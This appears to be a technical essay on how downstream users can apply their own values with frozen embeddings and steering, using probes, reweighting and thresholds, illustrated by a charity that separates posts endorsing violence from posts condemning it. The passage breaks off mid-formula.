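# Steering behavior with frozen embeddings designed by someone else

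## Who supplies an embedding, who uses it, and what each can change

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a machine-learning model uses to represent an input such as a sentence or a photograph. Search engines, recommendation systems and content filters use embeddings because software can compare vectors much more easily than texts, and embedding models give related texts vectors that lie close together. Training a good embedding model takes more data and computing power than most organizations have, so a few companies and laboratories (the providers) train the models, and far more downstream parties build on them without any say in the design.

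A downstream party that cannot redesign an embedding may still want its software to act on the party's own values. Whether the party can achieve this reliably depends first on what the provider lets it inspect and change.

A charity that monitors social media after violent attacks might want to separate posts that endorse the violence from posts that condemn it, so that its small staff can report only the endorsements. One post might read "he had it coming, more of this please", and another "nobody has this coming, and anyone asking for more of it should be ashamed". The posts share a topic and many words, so a keyword list is nearly useless for telling them apart. The charity may also disagree with its embedding provider about hard cases, such as a sour joke or a defense of armed resistance.

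### From text to vector

OpenAI sells embeddings through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. OpenAI's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*, shows the exchange in a few lines of code. The charity would send a string of text and the name of a model, and get back 1,536 numbers from the smaller of the two current models or 3,072 from the larger. Embedding 62,500 pages with the smaller model costs about a dollar. OpenAI scales every vector to length 1, so the charity can compare two texts by multiplying their vectors' matching coordinates and adding the products. The sum is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and a higher sum means the texts are more closely related.

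A neural network computes the numbers by passing its input through a series of layers. Each layer combines the coordinates of the vectors it receives, using a large table of weights, and produces new vectors for the next layer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network does well at a task the provider picked. For an embedding model, the task is usually to put texts that belong together, according to the training data, near one another and to push other texts apart. After training stops, the weights stay fixed and determine which vector any given text gets.

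Some consequences of the provider's choices are easy to spot. OpenAI's guide warns that both models have no information about events after September 2021. If admirers of someone who carried out an attack after that date use his name as praise, the charity's software receives a vector from a model whose training data did not include that use of the name.

The vectors inside the network are its activations. A chat model produces them too, at every layer and for every word or piece of a word it processes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as the form in which a language model encodes its internal state, and notes that as raw numbers they are opaque to humans. An embedding model typically makes its output from the activations of its last layer, so embeddings and activations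 are closely related. In practice, they differ in who can handle them.

A model is frozen when a downstream party uses it without changing the provider's weights. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard notation for building on such a model, in which *f* is the provider's model and *f*ₗ(*x*) is its activation at layer *l* on input *x*. The downstream party collects examples with labels *z* (here, "endorses" or "condemns") and trains a second, much smaller model *g* to predict *z* from *f*ₗ(*x*). Training *g* begins after *f* is fully trained and does not change *f*.

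### Vectors only

That one-way flow matters most for a customer who has only API vectors. The charity can train any *g* on them and use the output however it likes, for example to flag a post, hide it or send it to a volunteer. This steers the charity's own system but leaves OpenAI's model unchanged. The embedding service accepts text, not vectors, so the charity cannot edit a vector and have the model continue from the edited version.

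Suppose the charity also rents a chat model to draft replies to people who report posts. A classifier trained on embeddings can stop a bad draft from going out, but it can't change how the chat model writes the next one. To do that, the charity has to act on the chat model itself. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which describes an IBM toolkit for controlling language models, groups the methods by what they act on: the prompt, the weights or architecture, the activations while the model runs, or the process that turns the model's predictions into text. An ordinary API customer has strong control through the prompt and can discard or rerank finished answers. The weights and activations stay on the provider's machines, so the customer can't add a vector to the activations.

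### Open weights

When a provider publishes a model's weights, a downstream party can download them, run the model on its own hardware, read the activations at any layer and overwrite them before the next layer uses them, without changing the weights. Goedecke (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, argues that until recently this was of little use because no open model was strong enough to justify the effort. He thinks DeepSeek-V4-Flash may have changed that. DwarfStar 4, a program for running it locally, came with rudimentary steering built in.

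If the weights are open, a party can also rewrite the model, which is then no longer frozen. Rewriting a model can be hard to distinguish from steering it. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, by writing a short program that altered some of its weights without any training. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) showed that this edit is equivalent to a kind of activation steering. It pushes the activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on their current values.

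Someone with access to a model's activations still doesn't know which of them affect its behavior. Belinkov reviews an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so the property was useless for the task. A classifier could still learn to read the property from the models' vectors. Likewise, the charity might accurately detect "endorses violence" in a chat model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information when it writes. That would be enough for a classifier, but steering works only if changing the activations changes what the model writes.

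### Controls that the provider runs

An intermediate level of access keeps the weights private but gives customers a few controls, offered by the provider or by a company hosting someone else's model. Anthropic tested this arrangement in 2024. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek*, selected developers could strengthen individual concepts inside Claude by choosing from a subset of the model's internal features (patterns of activation that researchers have matched to concepts). In return, Anthropic asked for feedback and a look at their projects. It told them not to use the interface in production and said it might change or discontinue the interface at any time.

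The start-up Goodfire went further and built a product, a hosted service announced in *Goodfire Ember* that let outsiders work with the features of models such as Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. In November 2024, Goodfire had argued in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* that this kind of control let a developer turn a trait up or down by degrees, or have it switch on only in certain situations, without collecting training data. That page carries a February 2026 notice that the demonstration and the API are deprecated. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire now advertises Silico, a platform for people who want to understand and debug their own model, with access on request.

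As Goedecke described the general situation by May 2026, people who used language models through an API could not steer them, and only OpenAI could identify or offer steering vectors for its GPT-5.5.

Providers do steer their own models, and one case became public in June 2026. Anthropic had released the same weights in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone, with extra safeguards on Fable. According to the original documentation, quoted in DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic would weaken Fable's answers to requests about building highly capable AI, using methods that included steering vectors, and would not notify the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported Anthropic's estimate that this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours, and about a day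 after the release the company apologized and said it would make the limits visible. Under the revised rules in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a request that triggers this safeguard in the company's apps goes to a weaker model, and the user sees a notice. In the API, such requests are refused by default, with a stated reason.

Frozen weights do not guarantee fixed behavior when someone else runs the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. The two have identical weights, but in 20.9% of Fable's trials a safeguard handed the rest of the task to a weaker model. A customer can measure such a difference if the provider offers both versions. If the provider had hidden the limit and sold only one version, the charity would have had little to compare it against.

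### Four routes for a value

A downstream party can try to impose a value on a frozen model in four ways, and how much each can achieve depends on the party's access to the model. It can classify inputs, as the charity does with posts. It can remove an attribute from the vectors, such as the writer's dialect, so that its classifier cannot penalize people for how they speak. It can add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. Or it can build a reward model, which scores outputs, and use the scores to train another model or select among its outputs.

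| Route | With API vectors | With open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Sorts the charity's own queue | Same, and can read any layer |
| Removing an attribute | Changes the charity's copies of the vectors | Can also change activations while the model runs |
| Adding a steering vector | Not possible | Possible at any layer |
| Scoring outputs | Can pick the best of several finished drafts | Can also train the drafting model on the scores |

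With a provider-run control, the provider decides which of these routes are open and for how long. For the reward route, the charity also needs the right to train a second model, because the scorer can use a frozen model but the model that learns from its scores changes.

### What "reliable" has to mean

The usual measure of how well a classifier works is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen endorsing post a higher score than a randomly chosen condemning post. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. For example, if three endorsing posts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two condemning posts score 0.6 and 0.2, the classifier ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

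AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff the charity chooses for flagging posts, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but a bit misleading in use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts endorse violence, and a cutoff catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. The AUROC can be well above 0.9, but the staff would still face 585 flagged posts, 495 of which don't endorse violence.

A method is reliable if it works on new inputs, leaves other behavior unchanged, outperforms a simpler method, and still works on a different model. A good score on one dataset is only a first step toward showing this.

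Test inputs have to differ from the training data in the ways that future inputs might. In OpenAI's worked example, a program learns to predict star ratings from the embeddings of food reviews, and its predictions are off by 0.39 stars on average for reviews held back from training. Those reviews come from the same shop as the training data, though. The charity's next batch may come from another platform, follow another attack, or use slang its volunteers have not labeled. When OpenAI tried to predict the exact number of stars, the program also did much better on one-star and five-star reviews than on those in between. People's values differ on the charity's in-between cases, so a good average could hide failure on the cases where the charity's own judgment was supposed to count.

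Side effects are the main worry with steering. Miehling and colleagues strengthened a small open model's attention to the instructions in a prompt. Up to a point, the model followed them better, though the quality of its answers fell. Past that point, quality fell further and the model also got worse at following instructions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that steers a model for four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer well for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated one. A charity that had checked its vector at one strength would know little about what it does at the next strength up.

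A probing score should be compared with the score of a simpler method. Belinkov asks what a score of 87.8 means on its own, and points to studies in which classifiers recovered a good deal of information even from randomized versions of a model. For the charity, an obvious baseline is a classifier that sees only the words of the post. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) show how much the choice of baseline matters. They used individual neurons of open-weight models to detect harmful text, and the neurons generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labeled examples. For steering, the natural baseline is prompting, which Goedecke thinks works better in most basic uses. For example, if the charity wants shorter replies from its chat model, it can ask for them in the prompt.

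Downstream users have the least control over whether an embedding stays available. Providers do retire embedding models, and a classifier built for vectors of 1,536 coordinates cannot accept a replacement model's vectors of 3,072. Users can also lose the controls while the model itself stays the same, as happened with Llama 3.3 70B when Goodfire withdrew its API. A customer who had tuned an application through that API could download the model's open weights and try to rebuild the same controls. Developers who had tuned applications using Claude's features would not have had this option, because Claude's weights are not public.

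## What an embedding keeps and drops about values

Even while an embedding service stays available, its vectors limit what a downstream party can do. The provider's model turns every text into the same number of coordinates, and those coordinates may reflect a difference that matters to the charity only weakly or not at all.

### Lost information

Suppose the charity has 10,000 posts, including 500 pairs in which one post endorses violence and the other condemns it, but the provider's model gives both the same vector. A classifier that uses only the vectors has to give both posts the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. It therefore makes at least 500 errors, or 5% of all posts, no matter how many labels the charity collects or what kind of classifier it trains. Guessing at random within each pair does no better on average.

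This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. For any function *t*, I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y), so computing something from X can't reveal more about Y than X already did. If X is a post, Y is the charity's label, *f* is the provider's model and *g* is the charity's classifier, then

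I(g(f(X));Y) ≤ I(f(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

The provider sets the middle term when it trains *f*, and the charity can't raise it by any choice of *g*.

In practice the limit is less strict than the example suggests. Two different posts rarely get the same 1,536 numbers. More often, posts with opposite labels get nearly the same vector, and the classifier needs many labeled posts to find the small difference. The inequality also restricts only what the charity can compute from the vectors alone. The charity still has the posts, so it can give its classifier their words as well.

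### Present and usable

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, so it is a poor guide to what a small classifier can do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* with the example of intercepted coded messages. The messages contain the enemy's full plans, which someone with unlimited computing power could recover, but an ordinary reader learns almost nothing from them.

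Their alternative, V-information, measures what a stated class of predictors can extract. Let V be the class, for example all linear classifiers, which score a vector by a weighted sum of its coordinates. Each predictor *f* in V takes a vector *x* and gives a probability *f*[*x*](*y*) to each label *y*. The remaining uncertainty is the smallest average penalty that any member of V can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

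H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for predictors that see no vector at all. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Suppose half the posts endorse violence. Without the vectors, a predictor can only give each post a 50% chance of endorsing violence, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. If the best linear classifier using the vectors assigns 90% probability to its prediction for every post and is right 90% of the time, its average log loss is about 0.47 bits. The vectors therefore hold about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of linearly usable information about the label.

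An embedding can contain enough information to determine whether a post endorses an attack and still give a linear classifier no usable information about it. Suppose the first of two coordinates is +1 for words of praise and −1 for words of blame, and the second is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. "It was great" and "it wasn't evil" endorse the attack, while "it wasn't great" and "it was evil" condemn it. If all four kinds of post are equally common, no weighted sum of the coordinates improves on giving every post a 50% chance of being an endorsement. However, the product of the two coordinates is +1 for every endorsement and −1 for every condemnation, so adding it as a third coordinate lets a linear classifier recover the full bit.

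Computation can therefore create usable information, as Xu and colleagues stress, but it can't create mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly notes that an embedding that encodes a property in a highly nonlinear form may hold much information about that property, even if a simple predictor can use little of it.

The four groups aren't equally common in real posts. Plain praise is probably far more common than negated blame, so a linear classifier that uses only the first coordinate would do well on average but fail on the negated posts.

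The charity could instead train a small neural network, which can learn the product. But richer classes need more labels. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating V-information from a sample is bounded by a term that grows with the complexity of V and another that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. With a few hundred labeled posts, a linear classifier may be the better choice even if the vectors hold more information than it can extract.

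### What training makes easy to read

Training pulls related texts together, so the definition of "related" strongly affects which differences stand out. Two posts about the same attack are related under most definitions, so training tends to pull them together whatever they say about it. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to the assumption behind text embeddings that a word's surroundings reveal its meaning, since opposites appear in much the same surroundings. According to *PRISM* (2025), ordinary embeddings capture whether two news articles cover the same event, but capturing political orientation requires an embedding built for that purpose.

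Experiments with images show that what an embedding keeps depends heavily on the training method. In *Substance or Style*, Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) altered photographs in 30 ways, such as blurring them or shifting their colors, and embedded the results. They then trained a small network to identify the alteration from the embedding alone. The network was right more than 93% of the time with each of the six embedding models they tested.

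SimCLR, which is trained to produce similar vectors for differently altered copies of the same picture, scored lowest, at 93.05%. Its vectors changed little with hue, saturation and brightness, but blurring was still detectable from them, even though the training alterations also included blurring. MAE, which is trained to fill in hidden parts of images, scored 97.67%.

The ranking changed when the network had to recognize artistic styles that were missing from its training data. It succeeded 86% of the time with vectors from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and 29% of the time with vectors from MAE. MAE's vectors held plenty of detail about familiar alterations, but in a form that didn't carry over to new ones.

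A clinic that sorts skin photographs by redness would have reason to avoid SimCLR. These results are weaker evidence about a lesion a few pixels wide, because most of the alterations changed much larger parts of the picture.

### Why a weighted sum often works

Researchers have read a surprising range of properties from neural networks with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a model's vectors. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) attributes this to the structure of transformers, the networks behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector. Attention, which moves information between words, and the last step, which scores every possible next word, both apply a linear map to that vector. If one of these linear steps has to recover a property in every context, the property must lie in the same few directions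 each time, so a linear probe can find it too.

To test the idea, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to do division in modular arithmetic, with a small neural network in place of its linear last step. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same vectors reached only about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe also worked. Saurez and colleagues contrast their explanation with an earlier one by Jiang and colleagues (2024), in which linear structure comes from next-word prediction and the way gradient descent (the usual training procedure) finds solutions. Both explanations could be partly right, and results from a toy arithmetic model can't settle the question for large language models.

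The theorem is of limited use to a downstream party because it covers only properties that one of the model's own linear steps already decodes. Those probably include "mentions violence" but might not include "endorses violence, as this charity understands it", especially for bitter jokes and defenses of armed resistance. Similar reasoning still applies to embeddings. The similarity of two vectors is a weighted sum of one vector's coordinates, with the other's as weights, so training on similarity favors properties that such sums can pick out.

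### Negation

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured how eight widely used open models handle negation, which may be the only difference between a post that endorses something and one that condemns it. He took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity and used software to negate the first sentence in each pair. When people had rated the pair very dissimilar, the models placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to the second sentence in over 99% of cases, which is unsurprising because a sentence and its negation share a subject. But the models also placed the negation closer about 23% of the time when people had rated the pair nearly equivalent.

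Truong and colleagues give an example from MPNet, another common embedding model. The sentence "Global warming is real" had a similarity of 0.81 to the statement that global warming is a hoax and 0.78 to the statement that it is undoubtedly real. If the charity searched for posts similar to a known endorsement, it could expect to find condemnations high on the list.

Poor similarity scores do not prove that the vectors have lost the negation. Cosine similarity adds up all the coordinates on fixed terms, and topic may simply outweigh everything else. Cao tested this without touching the models. For each coordinate, he measured how much it helped to place a sentence nearer its paraphrase than its negation, and averaged this over the training examples. He then gave coordinate *k* the weight

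w_k = exp(a·v_k) / Σ_i exp(a·v_i),

where v_k is the average contribution, rescaled so that the largest is 1, and *a* controls how strongly the weights favor helpful coordinates.

SemAntoNeg is a test that mixes negations with antonyms and offers three candidate paraphrases, so guessing gets 33.3%. The eight models' average accuracy rose from 59.2% to 73.7% with weights learned from 200 examples, and only to 75.2% with a thousand. The method needs only the vectors, so an API customer can use it.

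Reweighting can't add information about a sentence, so the frozen vectors must already have encoded the negation. A linear classifier gains little from the method itself, because it already learns its own weight for each coordinate. The experiment does show the charity that the vectors contain information about negation that its classifier could use.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Weights learned from simple negations, such as "is" and "is not", improved accuracy on SemAntoNeg by only 2.4 points on average. They also lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings by about one point, but this is a small loss, and a user can keep the original vectors for other tasks. For the charity, the small gain from simple negations suggests labeling posts that reverse their meaning in many different ways, including by irony.

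### Repairs that change the model

Anyone with access to the weights can also retrain the embedding model. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four kinds of negation and two kinds of hedged statement for each of about 31,000 sentences. They then fine-tuned MPNet to embed each sentence closer to its hedged versions and farther from its negations. The similarity between "Global warming is real" and the hoax sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39.

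They tested the result on NevIR, which gives a model two documents and two contrasting queries and counts a success only if the model ranks the documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The original MPNet scored 8.1%. A score below chance is possible because a model that ignores the contrast ranks the documents the same way for both queries and always fails. Fine-tuning raised MPNet's score to 40.6%.

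On the retrieval tasks of MTEB, a standard collection of embedding tests, the score fell from 43.1 to 35.8, while the classification score rose from 65.1 to 69.7. The charity does classification, so it might accept this trade, but a search company probably wouldn't. A provider that sells one model to both has to choose which task to favor.

Stance is harder to capture than negation because people can oppose something without using any negative word. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) tested whether models could find arguments for the side of a question named in the instructions. The untuned models mostly matched arguments by topic, regardless of side. Fine-tuning them on many hard examples of one kind made them more sensitive to stance but could make them worse at matching the topic, which the paper calls topical collapse.

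A more balanced set of examples made all the models sensitive to topic again. Artificial examples with the stance reversed made them rely less on telltale words. Adding an ordinary keyword search covered some remaining gaps in specialized subjects. Someone with frozen vectors can also add keyword search, because it works on the original text.

### Applying the rule outside the model

Some failures disappear when the user stops relying on the similarity score for logic, such as negation. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, studied CLIP, which places images and texts in one space so that a text query can retrieve pictures. CLIP was good at finding an object, with an AUROC of 0.88. Adding "no" before the object hardly changed the ranking of pictures, so the AUROC for finding pictures without the object was 0.11, far worse than guessing. Five versions of CLIP that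 other researchers had fine-tuned for negation or word order scored between 0.09 and 0.19.

The text vectors did encode the "no", but the signal was too weak. Subtracting the vector for an object's name from the vector for its negation gave a similar direction for different objects, and ranking pictures along that direction gave an AUROC of 0.70. Alshehri and colleagues split each query vector into a part built from the vectors of the objects it named and a remainder that encoded words like "no" and "and". The object part dominated the score, so naming an object raised the score of pictures that contained it. Strengthening the remainder raised the AUROC for "no X" queries to about 0.66. For "neither X nor Y" queries, the remainder pointed the wrong way, and strengthening it didn't help.

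They solved this by using CLIP only to estimate how likely the object was to be present, *p*, and computing 1 − *p* themselves. The AUROC rose to 0.887.

The charity can use this approach for rules that combine several judgments. For example, to find posts that mention an attack and don't come from news outlets, it can train two classifiers and combine their answers in its own software. Detecting endorsement is a different problem because the negation is in the post itself, so the vector has to represent it.

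### Moral and cultural content

The evidence so far suggests that embeddings usually keep a good deal of evaluative information but mix it with other content. OpenAI's star-rating example is consistent with this, since its reviews were all about food.

*Value Entanglement* (2026) examined two embedding models that customers can reach only through an API, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and one of Google's Gemini models. For each kind of value, including moral, grammatical and economic, the researchers embedded two sets of adjectives and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. In the OpenAI model, the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.58, and test sentences' scores along them correlated at 0.80. The Gemini results were very similar. Moral and economic value were essentially uncorrelated in the OpenAI model (−0.06).

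Anyone who built a "morally good" score this way could end up marking people down for bad grammar. A classifier trained on labeled posts is more likely to separate morality from grammar, if the training set includes ungrammatical posts with both labels.

Open-weight language models distinguish between kinds of moral concern. Most studies of this use Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into categories such as care/harm and loyalty/betrayal. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained six linear probes, one per category, and found that their directions overlapped but did not merge into a single "moral" direction. The average cosine between them was 0.26, higher than for a comparable set of non-moral concepts, so a probe for one moral concern will tend to respond somewhat to the others.

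*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models and found that this structure appears during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and that later training changes parts of it. Providers choose that later training, so two versions built from the same pretrained model can represent a moral concern differently.

The evidence on cultural values is weaker so far. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios with two defensible choices, placed on two axes from cross-cultural survey research: obedience versus emancipation, and sacred versus secular. They trained linear probes on the activations of four open-weight models to predict which option each model would choose. Since a model may pick the same side most of the time, the probes should be compared with a baseline that always predicts the model's more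 frequent choice.

| Model | Obedient–emancipative: probe / baseline | Extra items right, of 60 | Sacred–secular: probe / baseline | Extra items right, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.7% / 90.0% | 4 | 93.3% / 63.3% | 18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.3% / 51.7% | 10 | 71.7% / 55.0% | 10 |
| a-vibe | 78.3% / 55.0% | 14 | 71.7% / 51.7% | 12 |
| T-lite | 95.0% / 63.3% | 19 | 93.3% / 53.3% | 24 |

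Gemma's 96.7% is the highest accuracy in the table but the least informative, because it is based on four items. All the margins are probably somewhat too large, because Didenko and colleagues tried every layer and reported the accuracy of the best one, without confirming it on a separate set of scenarios.

Even a perfect score here wouldn't answer the charity's question, because the labels were the models' own choices. A model's activations may well predict its next choice without containing a usable version of someone else's standard. The directions also differed between models. Among the three models with vectors of the same length, in four of six comparisons the value directions looked no more alike than random vectors.

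### Limits set by the number of coordinates

A vector with a fixed number of coordinates can support only so many different groupings of the same documents. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, worked out a limit for search. Take *n* documents and require that for every possible set of *k* of them, some query ranks exactly that set on top, with a gap of at least 2γ between the lowest-scoring document inside the set and the highest-scoring one outside. If all vectors have length 1, the number of coordinates *d* must satisfy

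d ≥ log C(n,k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n,k) is the number of such sets. The proof is a packing argument. Queries for different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so a ball of radius γ around each one touches no other, and only a limited number of these balls fit in *d* dimensions.

With a gap of 0.2, an embedding needs at least 12 coordinates to be able to return any pair out of a million documents, and at least 3,296 to return any set of 1,000. OpenAI's larger embedding model has only 3,072.

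Weller and colleagues also built a test, LIMIT, with queries as simple as "Who likes apples?" Each query has two right answers among 50,000 short documents, and the embedding models they tested struggled to get 20% of the right answers into their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 documents, the best embedding model put fewer than 60% of the right answers in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the 46 documents as text, answered all 1,000 queries correctly.

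The number of coordinates doesn't explain most of this failure. Weller and colleagues found that 12 coordinates are enough for the small version if one adjusts the vectors directly. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved that when each query has a fixed number of right answers, the number of coordinates needed for nearly the best possible gap grows only logarithmically with the number of documents.

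In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) froze document vectors from real models and used the known right answers to search for the best possible query vector for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these query vectors retrieved over 95% of the right documents, even with a small model whose vectors have 768 coordinates. The models' own query vectors rarely retrieved more than 50%.

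A linear classifier resembles a single query vector with a cutoff. The charity needs only one or a few groupings of posts and can tolerate some mistakes, so the limit on which groupings are possible hardly affects it. The limit matters more to a platform that lets each user group posts their own way with the same vectors. Some of the groupings users want will be impossible, and the theorem can't be used to tell which ones.

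The search by Wikum and colleagues also doesn't show that a classifier will work, because it used the right answers for the same documents it was ranking. With 1,536 coordinates, a linear classifier can fit any labeling of 1,537 posts, even a random one, unless the vectors all lie in a single hyperplane. A good fit at this size is therefore no evidence that the classifier will work on new posts. When Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model on questions that require reasoning, it retrieved 98% of the right documents for the training questions and 25% for new ones.

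## Training a linear probe to apply one's own values

A linear probe is the simplest way for the charity to automate its own judgment. The charity labels some posts, and a standard fitting procedure finds the weighted sum of each vector's coordinates that best reproduces the labels. The provider has already decided which vector each post gets, but the charity decides what counts as an endorsement, which posts to label, and how many false alarms it will accept for each endorsement caught.

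### Writing the rule and labeling posts

A rule such as "praises an attack or calls for another one" settles most posts, but not a sour joke about the victims, a general defense of armed resistance, or a post that quotes an attacker in order to mock him. If the rule doesn't cover armed resistance, volunteers will label those posts according to their own politics, and the probe will learn the resulting mixture. If two volunteers separately label the same few hundred posts, their disagreements will show where the rule is incomplete, and the charity can extend it. Settling disagreements by majority vote instead would let whoever happened to volunteer decide the hard cases.

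Endorsements are also rare. If one post in 100 endorses violence, labeling 5,000 random posts yields only about 50 that do. Searching for typical phrases finds them faster, but a probe trained on the results may learn little beyond those phrases.

Plenty of ordinary posts can partly make up for a shortage of endorsements. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam detectors on one to ten spam emails. Using 1,750 legitimate emails instead of one per spam email raised the AUROC of their five best probes by 0.045 on average. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate emails, the probes caught 9 percentage points more spam. When the probes were tested on text messages, the AUROC rose by only 0.012, and the share of spam caught fell by 3 points.

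The researchers also had a chatbot write extra spam. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but using ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because they began to detect the chatbot's style. All of these results may somewhat overstate how well the probes work, since the researchers kept only test emails that the underlying model could already classify correctly when asked.

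### Fitting the weights

Logistic regression gives a post with vector *x* the probability

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here *w* is a list of 1,536 weights, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The label *y* is 1 for an endorsement and 0 for anything else. Fitting means choosing *w* and *b* to minimize

Σ_i −[y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ‖w‖².

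The sum grows when the probe is confidently wrong, and the last term keeps the weights small. The charity picks λ by trying several values on labeled posts it left out of the fitting.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to *w* is zero, which means that

w = (1/2λ) Σ_i (y_i − p_i) x_i.

The weights are therefore a combination of the labeled posts' own vectors. Putting this into the formula for a new post *x* gives the score

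w·x + b = (1/2λ) Σ_i (y_i − p_i)(x_i·x) + b.

Since OpenAI's vectors have length 1, x_i·x is the cosine similarity between labeled post *i* and the new post. Each labeled endorsement raises the score in proportion to its similarity to the new post, and each labeled condemnation lowers it. The posts that are hardest for the probe to classify get the most weight. The charity's labels determine the direction of each post's effect, but the provider's model determines all the similarities.

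The formula also explains how a probe can work when similarity search fails. The derivative with respect to *b* is also zero, so the terms (y_i − p_i) add up to zero. If posts about an attack resemble one another because of their topic, that shared similarity cancels out, leaving only the differences that make a new post slightly more similar to endorsements than to condemnations. Cao's experiments with negation suggest that embeddings often contain such differences.

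The probe's weights work only with this model's vectors, so the charity should keep its labeled posts in case it has to retrain the probe on another model's vectors.

### Setting the threshold

The charity still has to decide how probable an endorsement must be before a volunteer looks at the post. Let c_m be the cost of missing an endorsement and c_f the cost of a false alarm. Flagging a post costs (1 − p)c_f on average, and ignoring it costs p·c_m. Flagging is cheaper when

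p > c_f / (c_f + c_m).

If a miss is ten times as bad as wasting a volunteer's time, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If the software instead reported posts to the police automatically, the charity might consider a false accusation four times as bad as a miss, which would put the threshold at 80%. The probe and its labels would be the same in both cases, and the charity couldn't determine from the vectors how bad each kind of error is.

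The formula assumes the probabilities are accurate. If the charity trained on equal numbers of endorsements and other posts, but only 1% of real posts are endorsements, the probe's probabilities will be far too high. The usual correction divides the odds by 99, the true ratio of other posts to endorsements. A post at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 99, or a probability of 8.3%. A volunteer using the 9% threshold would not see that post.

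A charity that distrusts the probabilities can compare cutoffs directly on labeled posts that have the real mix. The cutoff in the earlier example caught 90 of 100 endorsements, with 495 false alarms. Suppose a stricter one catches 70, with 99 false alarms. The looser cutoff finds 20 more endorsements but produces 396 more false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss is at least about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A small charity may instead end up choosing its cutoff based on how many posts its volunteers can read in a day.

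### Why a good fit proves little

A linear classifier can fit even random labels when there are no more posts than coordinates. With 1,000 labeled posts, requiring w·x_i + b to equal +1 for each endorsement and −1 for each other post gives 1,000 linear equations in 1,537 unknowns (the weights and the constant). These equations have a solution for every possible list of labels if the vectors are in general position, which here means that no vector is a linear combination of the others with coefficients adding up to 1. Reposts violate this condition because their vectors are identical and so can't get different labels, but most sets of distinct posts probably satisfy it.

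A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 extends the count to larger sets. With *n* posts in general position and *d* coordinates, linear classifiers can produce

2 Σ_{k=0}^{d} C(n − 1, k)

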